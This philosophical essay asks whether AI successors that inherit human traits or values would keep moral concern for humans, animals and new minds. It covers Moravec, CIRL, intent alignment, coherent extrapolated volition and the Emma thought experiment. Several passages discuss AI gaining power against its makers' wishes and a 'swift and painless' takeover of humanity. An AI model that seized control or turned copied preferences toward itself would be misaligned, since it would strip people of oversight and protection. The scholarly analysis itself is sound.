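# Passing human values on to artificial successors: would moral concern carry over?

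## Artificial successors and what it means for moral concern to carry over

An artificial successor is a machine mind, or a group of them, that takes over from humans the power to decide the future. People who imagine such successors often give them a human personality, human values, or a record of what people wanted. If machines like that take over, will they care about the humans they replace, about elephants and battery hens, and about new kinds of minds that nobody has met yet?

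Human-like machines would not necessarily be humane. A son can share his father's temper and sense of humor, take over his shipping business, and still leave him in a bad nursing home.

Many scholars have asked the reverse question, whether humans ought to care about machines. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) searched the full text of 270 publications on this question and traced the theme back to Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot." The play raises both questions, since a Humanity League campaigns on behalf of enslaved robots, and the robots then rise against the people who made them.

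### What Moravec and Minsky expected machines to inherit

The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University set out the idea of machine heirs in his book *Mind Children* (1988). For billions of years, genes carried nearly everything that one generation passed to the next. As animals began to learn and humans began to teach each other through language, more and more of this inheritance moved out of the genes. Moravec argued that once machines can build and improve themselves, culture can go on without human bodies, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". Leithauser (1989) quoted this line in the *New Yorker* article *No Loyalty to DNA*.

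The book also describes a machine inheriting a single person's mind. In *After Life*, his adaptation of the book, Moravec (1989) describes a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain, writes a program that models that layer, and gives the patient a button that switches from the tissue to the program. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer, until the skull is empty and a computer is running the mind.

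In Moravec's scheme, robots would get their skills from human culture, but their kindness would depend on an engineer building it in. He expected robots to learn by conditioning. An internal success signal would make an action more likely, and a trouble signal would make it less likely. More advanced robots would also simulate the world around them, including the mental states of other beings. An engineer could then add a module that sends a trouble signal whenever the simulation shows someone in distress, and the robot would learn to act kindly because unkind acts set off the signal.

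Moravec later relied more on the idea that robots would inherit human values. He told Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, that robots would learn everything they know from people and that their goals would be imitations of human ones. Platt compared a machine developing from its first programming to a child growing from its parents' DNA, and reasoned that machines should therefore retain many human priorities and values. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, wrote of machines that would "share our goals and values". But a machine could retain many human priorities, such as its equivalents of winning, eating well and looking after its own, without retaining any concern for people.

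Platt reports that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's book was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Leithauser found it invigorating but faulted Moravec for giving too little attention to its darker moral implications.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, foresaw a similar future arriving by a different route. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he expected people to replace their worn-out organs, then attach accessories to their brains, and eventually replace the brain as well. He argued that copying a brain would not require every detail, because each system in it tolerates variation in the smaller systems below it. Reproducing the effects that each part has on the others should be enough. Memories might also take up little storage. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments in which nobody took in more than about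 two bits a second for long. At that rate, a hundred years of twelve-hour days would add up to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold.

Minsky pictured the machine inheriting the whole person, and he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them". The successors would then be the humans who converted, so whether they would care about humans is mainly a question about the people who did not convert. The question also arises for the new minds that Minsky expected people to compose to order, which he called "mind-children", after Moravec. He asked what these minds should know, how many there should be and who should decide their attributes, but he left those questions open. He closed by demanding that the long work of evolution not end in waste, a demand that machines could fully meet without caring about anyone.

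In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) relays a guest's account of a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. The host said they could upload their minds instead.

### Four kinds of successor

Moravec and Minsky ran together several kinds of successor, which differ in how anything human would get into the machine.

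One kind of successor is an emulation or imitation of a particular person. An emulation is a computer model of the person's brain, detailed enough to behave as the person would, like the one Moravec's surgeon builds. An imitation is built from records of what the person said and did. Leithauser describes an example, also from *Mind Children*, in which someone wears a miniature device every day for years and its recordings become the memory of a new mind. If the copy is good, its concern for others starts out the same as the original person's, but it can change afterward. Moravec expected uploaded people to start editing themselves almost at once, beginning with their capacity for boredom.

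A designed population differs in that its makers choose its traits and values. Minsky's composed minds fall into this category, as does a proposal by the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) worked out a commercial example in which fully automated companies are built around an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's "Laws of Robotics", perhaps the whole of corporate law, with relative weights to settle conflicts between the rules. He argued that nobody would have to force such machines to serve, since a designer can build a robot that enjoys the role.

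An AI that learns from human data and then gains power against its makers' wishes would be an unintended successor. Any human character it has would come from that data or from its makers' attempts to shape its behaviour. Moravec's nearest case is a company's robotic research division in space, left unsupervised when the parent company fails. He described what remains to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

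People may also hand decisions over to AI step by step, without a takeover. Platt sketches how a company would automate its assembly lines first, then bookkeeping, product design and finally management. Households would buy a robot that cleans, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. Moravec offered this as reassurance because every purchase is a free choice, but someone who chooses a cleaner, and later a better cleaner, has never chosen who should run the world. In such a handover, the machines' character depends largely on what customers will pay for. Moravec expected this too, since he thought only companies with services that interested humans would earn enough to survive.

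Real events could mix these. A designed population might escape its designers' control, and a company might sell imitations of dead founders as managers. People also disagree about whether such heirs would be good ones. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, regards AIs as humanity's descendants.

### Traits, values and preferences

Talk of machines "with human values" tends to cover personality traits, values and preferences. A personality trait is a stable tendency to feel and behave in a certain way, such as agreeableness. A value is something an agent holds to be good or worth protecting in general, such as fairness. A preference ranks particular outcomes and may not follow from the agent's values. Moravec used "character" for all three at various times: what a robot likes to do, the laws at a company's core, and tendencies like aggressiveness and wanderlust.

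In ordinary people, personality and preferences don't always reflect values. One example would be a landlord in a village with a strict caste system. He is warm, patient and slow to quarrel, and tenants of his own caste adore him. He also believes that people of the lowest caste have earned their misery and that it would be wrong to relieve it. If anything, his agreeableness makes this cruel value worse, because people listen to him. He wants the new well to go on the east side of the village, which may be because of his views on caste or just because he lives there. The village doctor, meanwhile, is rude to everybody but gets up at three in the morning for anyone who is ill.

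If an engineer copied a landlord's pleasant manner into a million machines, the machines would be pleasant too, but whether they would dig a well for the lowest caste would depend on what else the engineer copied.

### Moral concern and its four measures

Moral concern means giving weight to how things go for another being for that being's own sake, and not as a means to something else. This rules out much that looks like care. Moravec, for instance, expected people to transfer the minds of dolphins, elephants and whales into computers, and to store the information in simpler creatures in data banks, so that future minds could build on the information the biosphere has accumulated. He also expected the machines to take an interest in humans, as humans take an interest in the origins of life, and to re-create human civilisation in simulation. Machines could have that kind of interest and still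 re-create the worst centuries along with the best.

An AI could also behave well without moral concern. *Mind Children*, a Foresight Institute blog post published almost twenty years after the book of that name, responds to an objection by the writer Michael Anissimov. He argued that AIs would not necessarily care about an invitation to join human society, because responsiveness to such invitations evolved in social groups over millions of years and will not appear in a machine without intense study and programming. The post accepts this but argues that it makes little difference, because the advantages of belonging to a civilisation are so great that AIs will have no other rational choice. Even if that is right, a being that keeps the peace for its own benefit has no moral concern in the sense defined here, and humans would lose this protection once machines could have a civilisation without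 them.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not anyone cares about them. An agent's moral circle is the set of beings to which it gives moral concern, and it can leave out some moral patients. On many accounts, a being is a moral patient only if it has phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. Such a being feels pain and doesn't just react to it. Harris quotes the philosopher Steve Torrance, who wrote in 1984 that a machine that perfectly imitated pain would add nothing to the misery in the universe and would not merit concern, while a machine that behaved identically but really was in agony would add to that misery and merit concern.

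Whether successors are moral patients is separate from whether they have moral concern. A machine might give great weight to others without feeling anything, or have strong feelings and disregard everyone else. For humans in a machine's power, how it uses that power matters more than whether it feels anything, though some will say that care requires feeling. Outsiders can also observe the machine's conduct.

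Moral concern can vary in four ways, and the first is whom it covers. Humans are a poor model here. Peter Singer and Agata Sagan wrote in 2009 that people's dealings with animals give no reason to be confident that they would recognise sentient robots as beings with moral standing. A successor that cared about exactly the same beings as humans do would repeat this failing and treat hens no better than we do.

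Moral concern also varies in weight, which shows in what an agent will give up for it. Leithauser quotes a passage in which Moravec describes fitting a large, dangerous robot with a detector that sends a pain signal when a human is near, so that the robot becomes shy of people and injures fewer of them. How much this reduces injuries depends on how strong that signal is relative to the robot's other signals. If it is weak, the robot will go around people only when the detour is short.

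Concern can also be for a being's welfare or for its wishes. Moravec told Platt that a fourth-generation household robot would explain to its owner why something they want to do is a mistake, "because it loves you". Parents treat small children this way. A successor that cared greatly about human welfare but not about human wishes might move all smokers, mountaineers and hermits into supervised housing.

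The remaining measure is stability, or whether concern lasts as the agent learns, edits itself or builds its replacement. Moravec thought the laws built into his company machines would fade once the machines left Earth, because little there would invoke them and no human voters would direct the redesigns. He hoped that such minds would split themselves into a detailed design, which changes often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which hardly changes, and that decency would survive in the constitution, partly because a good reputation is useful. He also expected constitutions to evolve by Darwinian selection, which implies that decency would last only while it helped the minds that had it survive.

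### Four questions about any successor

To ask whether moral concern would carry over is to ask four things about a given successor.

For moral concern to carry over, artificial successors would have to acquire it, direct it at humans, have enough of it, and keep it. They might acquire it from a copied brain, through a module like Moravec's, or as a by-product of learning from human text, though Anissimov doubted that it would arrive by accident. It might not be directed at humans, since a machine that took over a mother's devotion to "my children" might apply the phrase to the next model of machine. Moravec assumed that preserving humans would take very few of the machines' resources, in which case a small amount of concern might be enough, but that depends on what else they could make from the same matter and energy. The concern would also have to survive copying, self-editing, and competition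 with machines that never had any.

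## Copying human preferences and acting on human wishes

Many human preferences contain the word "me", and an engineer who copies them into a machine has to decide what that word will refer to.

Suppose Anna has 100 units of money. She spends 80 on herself and 15 on her family, and gives 4 to other people and 1 to animals. These figures are illustrative, but most people do spend most of their money on themselves and their families.

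An engineer now copies Anna's preferences into a machine without error and gives it 100 units of its own. If "me" then means the machine, it will spend 80 units on itself, perhaps on faster chips and a backup power supply. "My family" will probably come to mean other machines of the same make, and they will get 15. Anna is now an outsider, who shares 4 units with everyone else on Earth and any machines that the copy regards as strangers. The copy is no more selfish than Anna, since it does for itself what she does for herself.

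The engineer could instead replace "me" with Anna's name throughout her preferences. This machine will spend 80 units on Anna and 15 on her family, and keep only what it needs to go on serving her.

A machine could also add up the preferences of many people. If ten people each have 100 units and divide them as Anna does, together they keep 800 for themselves and give 150 to their families, 40 to other people and 10 to animals. A machine that followed these totals would give 99% of the units to humans and 1% to animals.

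| Who divides 100 units | Machines | Anna | Other humans | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna herself | 0 | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| A copy whose "me" is the copy | 95 | a sliver of 4 | the rest of the 4 | 1 |
| A machine that keeps "Anna" fixed | 0 | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| A machine that adds up ten people like Anna | 0 | about 8 | about 91 | 1 |

Animals get 1 unit in every row because Anna's wish to help them does not refer to Anna. A wish that hens should not suffer is about the same hens whoever holds it. Self-referring preferences, such as those for one's own children, town or country, include "me" or "mine" in their content, so what they are about changes when another agent adopts them.

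The preference for humans may work like this too. People who say that humans come first may mean *Homo sapiens*, whichever beings are the most intelligent, or "our kind". All three refer to humans as long as humans are the most intelligent beings and the ones speaking. A machine that adopted "the most intelligent come first" would put itself first once it became more intelligent than people, and a machine that adopted "our kind comes first" would do so immediately.

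Philosophers disagree about whether the copy that spends 80 units on itself has the same preference as Anna. According to Turner (2009), *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the orthodox view is that the content of a desire is a proposition, such as "Anna has 80 units". A machine with the same desire would then want Anna to have them. David Lewis and Roderick Chisholm held that the content is a property the desirer wants to have, such as having 80 units. On their view the selfish machine is the faithful copy. Their view handles first-person thoughts well. Turner imagines looking into a mirror without realising it, seeing a man with an ink spot on his collar, and thinking "His collar is stained." He has a true belief about himself, but he will not reach for his own collar until he thinks "my collar is stained".

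A machine that learns by imitating people in general will probably pick up the selfish form of their preferences, because the spending of a thousand people fits the rule "each person spends most on themselves", not "everyone spends most on Anna".

### Human wishes as evidence

An online essay, *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, raises the question of what happens when someone copies values containing such self-referring pointers from humans to AIs. A commenter doubted that this was a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. The machine watches a particular person, so it can learn that *this person* wants something without wanting it too.

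A machine that has learned what people want could adopt their goals as its own or help them achieve those goals. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had proposed the method in the 1990s, took up this distinction with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The paper gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. If the robot simply adopted their goals, it would want coffee too. The paper instead gives the robot one fixed objective, to do well by the human's goals, so that it treats everything it sees people do as evidence about what those goals are. A robot like this would see Anna reach for the coffee pot and bring her a cup.

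The older method has a second flaw. It assumes that the person acts as efficiently as she would alone, but watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains and shows where the spare beans are.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a human and a robot, which other researchers call an assistance game. The game has a set *S* of possible states of the world and a set of actions for each player. A rule *T* gives the probability of each next state once both have acted, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A reward function R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) turns the state and the two actions into a number, where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. In each round both players see the state, act, see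 what the other did and receive the same reward.

In Anna's case, θ could hold the weights she puts on herself, her family, other people and animals. The reward function refers to all of them by name, so the weight she puts on herself still applies to Anna, not the robot, when the robot calculates the reward.

In the paper's small example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely.

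Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below a third. If the robot sees two staples, it learns that θ is between 0 and 1/3. Its average guess is 1/6, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it can do no better than act as if θ equalled that average. Ninety staples would then be worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 and the mixed batch only 50, so the robot makes staples. It has no use for them itself and makes them only because she seems to like them.

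The human also has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will go on to make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that sees one of each will make the mixed batch, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. This is her best choice when 1 + 50 is at least as much as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was working alone would take the same action as proof that θ was exactly 0.5.

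*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes similar behaviour in a cooking task, where the human sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation where a human steered a robot around a grid with some places worth more than others, and the robot then had to steer itself. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more from a human who toured the valuable spots than from one who went straight to the best spot and stayed there. It also did best when it assumed that the human was neither perfectly rational nor acting at random. This is relevant to Anna, since real people are also somewhere in between.

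The assistance game solves the problem of the word "me" by stipulating that the robot's payoff is the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with an employee, who has desires of their own. In AI, they write, misalignment comes entirely from missing information, since a designer who could write down the right reward function could program it in. That claim is the most doubtful step, because engineers train most current AI systems on text and feedback instead of writing their objectives by hand, so a system may end up with an objective that nobody intended. The game gives no method for building a real machine with the payoff it stipulates.

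The calculation of the best strategies also assumes that both players can agree on them in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". Unlike a coffee robot, a successor would get no new evidence about θ once people no longer existed, or no longer did anything that revealed what they wanted. It would keep acting on the average guess it held when someone last corrected it.

### Trying to do what Anna wants

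The assistance game gives the AI roughly the motive that the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls "intent alignment". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined this as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do".

"What you want" has two readings. Suppose Anna gave up caffeine last week and her assistant, not knowing this, brings her an espresso. If "what Anna wants" means what she wants, whatever it is, then the assistant is trying to do what she wants and has got a fact wrong. It will switch to decaf as soon as it finds out. If the phrase means the thing she in fact wants, which is decaf, then the assistant is not trying to bring her that at all. Philosophers call the first reading *de dicto* and the other *de re*. Christiano means the *de dicto* one, so an AI can be intent-aligned and still make bad mistakes, including mistakes about what its principal wants. (The principal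 is whoever the AI acts for.)

A machine with the fixed goal of making decaf would do well on the *de re* reading this week. If Anna went back to espresso, it would start to fail, and it would have no reason to care that she had switched. The *de dicto* assistant keeps up with her, which is a large advantage over decades. But an assistant that talks to Anna all day will influence what she wants, and it could nudge her towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. Whether this still counts as trying to do what she wants depends on whether she would object to the nudging, and Christiano's short definition does not settle that.

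Intent alignment is different from sharing human values. The landlord thinks that people of the lowest caste have earned their misery. An AI intent-aligned with him would put the new well where he wanted it and help him keep those people away from it. An AI that shared the village doctor's values would get up at three in the morning to help them, whatever the landlord wanted. The intent-aligned AI has moral concern for the landlord at most, and more for his wishes than for his welfare. Everyone else gets what he would give them. If its principal is Anna, other people and animals get the 5 units that she would have spared.

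Conitzer illustrates one vision of alignment with a parable in which humans serve ants. The human narrator helps kill an anteater and feels deep satisfaction. When the ants later begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans are unsure whether to respond. They keep supporting the remaining ants and are not especially troubled. An AI could likewise work diligently on the tasks people gave it without being much troubled when people began to disappear.

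An intent-aligned assistant is not Anna's successor while she is alive and making the decisions. It becomes one if she dies or loses interest, or if the world becomes so complicated that her instructions no longer determine much of what it does. Someone then has to decide whose wishes count, and what the assistant should do on questions where that person never had a view.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

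Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed an answer to the question of what a very powerful AI should aim for. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished what people decide from what they would want if they understood the situation better. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and chooses box A, but you know it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but leave him without the diamond, so to help him you have to ask what he would choose if he knew what you know.

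The AI would do this for all of humanity. It would model each person's mind and work out what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were the kind of person they would like to be, and had spent longer maturing alongside everyone else. Then it would look for wishes that these extrapolated people share. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the aim is for the AI to act in our best interests without anyone having to program a list of them. Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that the same collective volition would also make the decisions about the AI's own code and might choose to replace the AI with something else.

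Extrapolating Anna's wishes would at least remove her ignorance. If she gives animals 1 unit because she has never seen the inside of a poultry shed, the extrapolated Anna might give them 10. But extrapolation would not necessarily remove her partiality. If ten extrapolated people each want 80 units for themselves, their wishes conflict, and they may agree only that everybody should have a decent share and that animals should get a little. Nobody knows how many units animals would get.

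*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI should help us discover. It holds that people have the detailed, particular morality of their own culture, and that rational argument will not reduce these moralities to one. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate towards, and takes a shifting collection of people with different goals as its target. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for some disagreement, since the AI would act where wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. But an AI that mostly held back would leave things as they are, which is bad for anyone the present arrangement treats badly, such as farmed hens.

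*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to human aspirations rather than human flaws, objects that nothing constrains the extrapolated wishes. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, the AI would deceive people. The paper proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. I think the point about deception is good, but these standards protect people from being lied to and do little to settle who should benefit. An AI could tell Anna the exact truth about poultry sheds and still run them.

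Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for alignment, and give sociopaths and sadists as examples. Extrapolating preferences would help with cruelty that comes from ignorance, but it might not help with a sadist who knows exactly what he is doing and does not want to be less cruel.

### Animals and other sentient beings

A machine that learned from average human behaviour would also learn how people treat farmed animals. Anna says she hates cruelty, but she buys the cheapest chicken in the shop. If the machine assumes that her purchases reveal what she wants, it will conclude that hens hardly matter to her. A machine that served ten people like her would run the chicken farms for them. Part of the 80 units she spends on herself goes on that chicken, so hens may well lose more through her shopping than they gain from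 her 1 unit of charity.

Some think that an AI acting on human wishes would also give animals the concern they are due. Russell argued in 2019 that people's preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that a machine that plans further ahead than people do might act on those preferences better than they do. He also thought it hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than humans do. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if animals ought to count, people who knew more and had thought for longer would say so, and the AI would act accordingly.

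Almost twenty years after Yudkowsky's proposal, Moret replied in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that we would not accept this answer if we were the ones excluded. Suppose the AI extrapolated only the wishes of the chief executive whose laboratory built it, or only the wishes of men. Even if the chief executive or the men turned out, on reflection, to care about everyone equally, the people left out would still refuse to entrust their future to that system if a version that included them was available. Animals are in the same position under Yudkowsky's proposal, because their interests count only as far as extrapolated humans care about them.

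He thinks their position is worse. People keep animals in factory farms, and if men had spent the past century keeping women in similar conditions, we would have much more reason to fear a version that consulted only men. The number of beings that suffer could also grow enormously. A civilisation that liked wild nature might spread it to other planets, along with the suffering of wild animals. It might run detailed simulations full of minds that can suffer, or an AI might build such minds into its own workings because they were useful. Digital minds are easy to copy, and it may be hard to tell whether they feel anything.

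Moret would have the AI extrapolate the wishes of every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. New beings would be included as they came into existence. He rejects the simpler rule of satisfying the wishes of whichever beings exist after the AI acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. Under his rule, the beings that already exist decide which new ones to create, knowing that the newcomers will count too.

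One objection is that ants and dust mites would outvote everyone else. Moret accepts that this could happen if the AI followed what these animals want now. He thinks it is much less clear if the AI extrapolates their wishes and looks for what all the volitions have in common, since an extrapolated ant might want to become something cleverer. But it is hard to say why a mind that knows more and thinks faster than any human would still be an ant's. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would look like, but points out that humans cannot work out their own either. That is a fair point, though people can at least argue about theirs and reject a bad guess.

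His rule also has trouble with minds that nobody in the group chose to create. If a rival power or aliens turned up with trillions of minds that had huge or peculiar wants, the AI would have to count them all.

There is also a practical case for including only humans. People who fear that an AI will leave them out can obstruct it or race to build their own, so a promise to include every human helps prevent conflict. Animals can't do either, which explains why developers might leave them out but gives no reason to think that they matter less. Moret claims only that there are strong reasons to include animals, which other reasons might outweigh, and he is unsure what anyone should try to build in practice.

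### Whether alignment would wrong the machine

The machines get nothing in three of the four rows of Anna's table. That is fine if they are tools, but if some of them are moral patients, making them serve humans may itself be mistreatment.

Bradley and Saad (2024) make this argument in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* through a story about Emma. A company called OpenMind builds her in the 2080s from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and the science of the day strongly suggests she is conscious. OpenMind tests her safety by tricking her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her and try again. They induce stress and fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. By the time customers can rent her, she has been through millions of subjective years of this.

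Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in OpenMind's treatment of Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, monitors her thoughts, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. A developer would have to avoid or justify each of these, and show that there were no further harms of a kind humans cannot imagine. Several look hard to avoid, because checking that a powerful system is safe usually involves watching it, confining it and testing it under false pretences.

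OpenMind might say that Emma's life is good on balance and that she would not otherwise have existed. Bradley and Saad doubt that her life is good, and they don't think a good life would settle the matter. If someone steals your philosophy books and leaves more than enough money to replace them, they have still wronged you. OpenMind might also say that a less scrupulous company would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned like this, their reasoning would create the race they were all afraid of.

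Moravec's idea of a robot that enjoys its role does not easily avoid the problem, because Emma cannot consent in advance to the process that makes her willing. I think his idea helps more with a machine that never had contrary wishes than with Emma, whose engineers overwrite wishes she already has.

Bradley and Saad extend the argument to future relatives of today's language models. They argue that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would require OpenMind to justify how it treats her, given how many copies it runs and for how long, so they do not need to show that such systems are conscious. They suggest a moratorium on more advanced systems until there is a plan for both problems or, failing that, bans on certain designs, funding for research on AI consciousness, taxes that discourage mistreatment and legal protection for systems that might be moral patients.

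*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to worry less. It argues that living things have goals of their own because they maintain themselves, whereas an AI gets its goals from its users and has no drive to survive or grow. On this view, an AI has no goals of its own that mistreatment could frustrate, and it is a mistake to call an AI agent upset. If that is right, it answers much of the case for concern about language models. But a system could perhaps feel pain without any drive to survive, and Bradley and Saad's argument needs only a small chance of that. The view does not help with Emma, because an emulation would have the fears and wants of the people whose brains were used to make it.

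## Successors modelled on particular people or on chosen traits

An engineer who copies Anna whole gets the 80 units she spends on herself along with the 1 she gives to animals. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça would copy people more selectively. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), they imagine that a disaster such as runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic is about to end human life, and they propose that humanoid robots carry on what people valued. They don't want extinction to happen or to come sooner. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler describes the robots as an insurance policy.

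Lavazza and Vilaça propose robots that would each imitate a particular person. Engineers would instruct an AI system until it behaved in typically human ways, and give it as much knowledge as possible. Each robot would hold its person's memories, some as stories and some as sensory records, and its makers would base its character on that person's life history. Lavazza and Vilaça do not propose uploading anyone's mind, which they consider difficult.

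Their example is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is a robot companion to Josie, a seriously ill girl. Josie's mother has commissioned a lifelike replica of her daughter's body and wants Klara to inhabit it and carry on as Josie if the girl dies, so Klara studies how Josie walks and talks. Klara is devoted to Josie, and even gives up some of the fluid in her own head as part of a plan to save her. If Klara had become a perfect Josie, a teenager's concern for others would have replaced her own, which might well have been a loss.

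Robots that imitated particular people would also copy their vices. Lavazza and Vilaça would therefore also give all the successors a shared set of traits, chosen by an algorithm. The traits they have in mind include rationality, an aversion to harming others, and liking what humans like. They expect such robots to start out without some of the selfish and aggressive tendencies that people inherit from evolution. Liking what humans like could bring back some of these tendencies, since people like winning and being obeyed.

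Erler objects that effort spent on successors might do more good if it went into preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that people can do both. This seems right, since people who install smoke alarms still buy fire insurance.

Erler's other doubt about the policy is harder to answer. If a rogue superintelligence caused the disaster, it would probably want the computing power that the successors needed. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a network of successors might already be in place and able to resist. But Erler points out that an AI that could hold off a rogue superintelligence could presumably have saved the humans too. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggested that the superintelligence might be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely, and gives Stuart Russell's example of an AI that infects everybody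 with cancer to find a cure as fast as possible.

### Who would choose the traits

Lavazza and Vilaça call the choice of traits "extremely problematic" because people disagree about morality. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), their reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they hope machine learning could make the choice more effective and less controversial.

Suppose a village of a hundred people has to decide whether to model its machines on the warm landlord who despises the lowest caste or the rude doctor who gets up at three in the morning. Seventy villagers belong to the landlord's caste and thirty to the lowest. The seventy give the landlord 9 out of 10 and the doctor 5. The thirty give the landlord 2 and the doctor 9. An algorithm that averages the scores gets 6.9 for the landlord and 6.2 for the doctor, so it picks the landlord. An algorithm that compares the lowest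 score each man gets from either caste picks the doctor, because his lowest is 5 and the landlord's is 2.

Both algorithms used the same data, and the data don't determine which one to use. Whoever wrote them had to decide whether a majority may overrule the people it treats worst. They also had to decide whose views to collect, and they did not include the hens.

Machine learning could still settle the factual parts of the dispute. If it showed that pleasant people are no more likely than rude ones to help a stranger, some of the seventy might change their scores. But that finding would give a villager who thinks the lowest caste deserves its misery no reason to change his or her score.

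Lavazza and Vilaça accept much of this, including that there is no "view from nowhere" and that successors would rest on human concepts in all relevant respects. They answer that people have made moral progress anyway, and that better tools might speed it up. But somebody has to recognise progress, and the landlord would not see a new well for the lowest caste as progress.

They also admit that scarcity could give the successors aggressive or predatory attitudes. They want the robots to have some freedom to adapt, and expect that nobody could predict how the robots would then treat each other. This is a serious weakness in an insurance policy, because the disasters it covers are likely to leave the survivors short of electricity and spare parts. If robots had to compete for batteries, a mild aversion to harming others might not last.

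### Good behaviour without moral motives

Lavazza and Vilaça claim that robot successors could be moral in effect without having moral motives. Their makers would give them the right dispositions, and these would lead them to do what a good person does.

A care robot could turn a bedridden patient every two hours because its makers trained it to, not for her sake, and she would get no bedsores. She may be better off with the robot than with a kind nurse who has thirty other patients and sometimes forgets to turn her.

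Suppose a nurse and a robot have both been turning a patient in bed, and the patient breaks her hip. The nurse, who turns her for her sake, will stop and think, because turning her now hurts. The robot will go on as before unless its training covered broken hips. Its makers can add that case, and later ones as they come up. But the successors in this proposal would live in conditions on Earth that no human had ever experienced, with no humans left to add the missing cases.

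A machine with moral concern for the patient could do what the nurse does, with or without feelings. The closest trait on Lavazza and Vilaça's list is an aversion to harming others, which need not include a wish to help them. A robot with only this aversion will not push a child into a river, but it may walk past a child who has fallen in.

### Whether successors without consciousness would preserve anything

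Erler's main reply is to ask how much a world would be worth if it contained only machine successors that felt nothing.

He first sets out the best case for them. Many philosophers think that a person survives as long as their earlier and later memories, beliefs and desires are linked by a strong enough chain of connections. If memories and desires are defined by their function, an unconscious machine could have both, and a person could survive as that machine. Surviving this way could even be good for the person, provided that some goods, such as knowledge, virtue or satisfied desires, don't depend on experience. On these assumptions, individual people could outlive the human species.

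Erler doubts the assumptions and also doubts that such a life would be worth much. He thinks few people would want extra years in which they were like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if they became superb pianists or finished a novel that no conscious being would ever read. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, where these systems advance science, morality and culture further than ever before without anyone being aware of it.

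Erler's sleepwalker example is convincing within its limits. People care whether their novel gets finished after they die, but mostly because they hope somebody will read it, and the example rules out readers.

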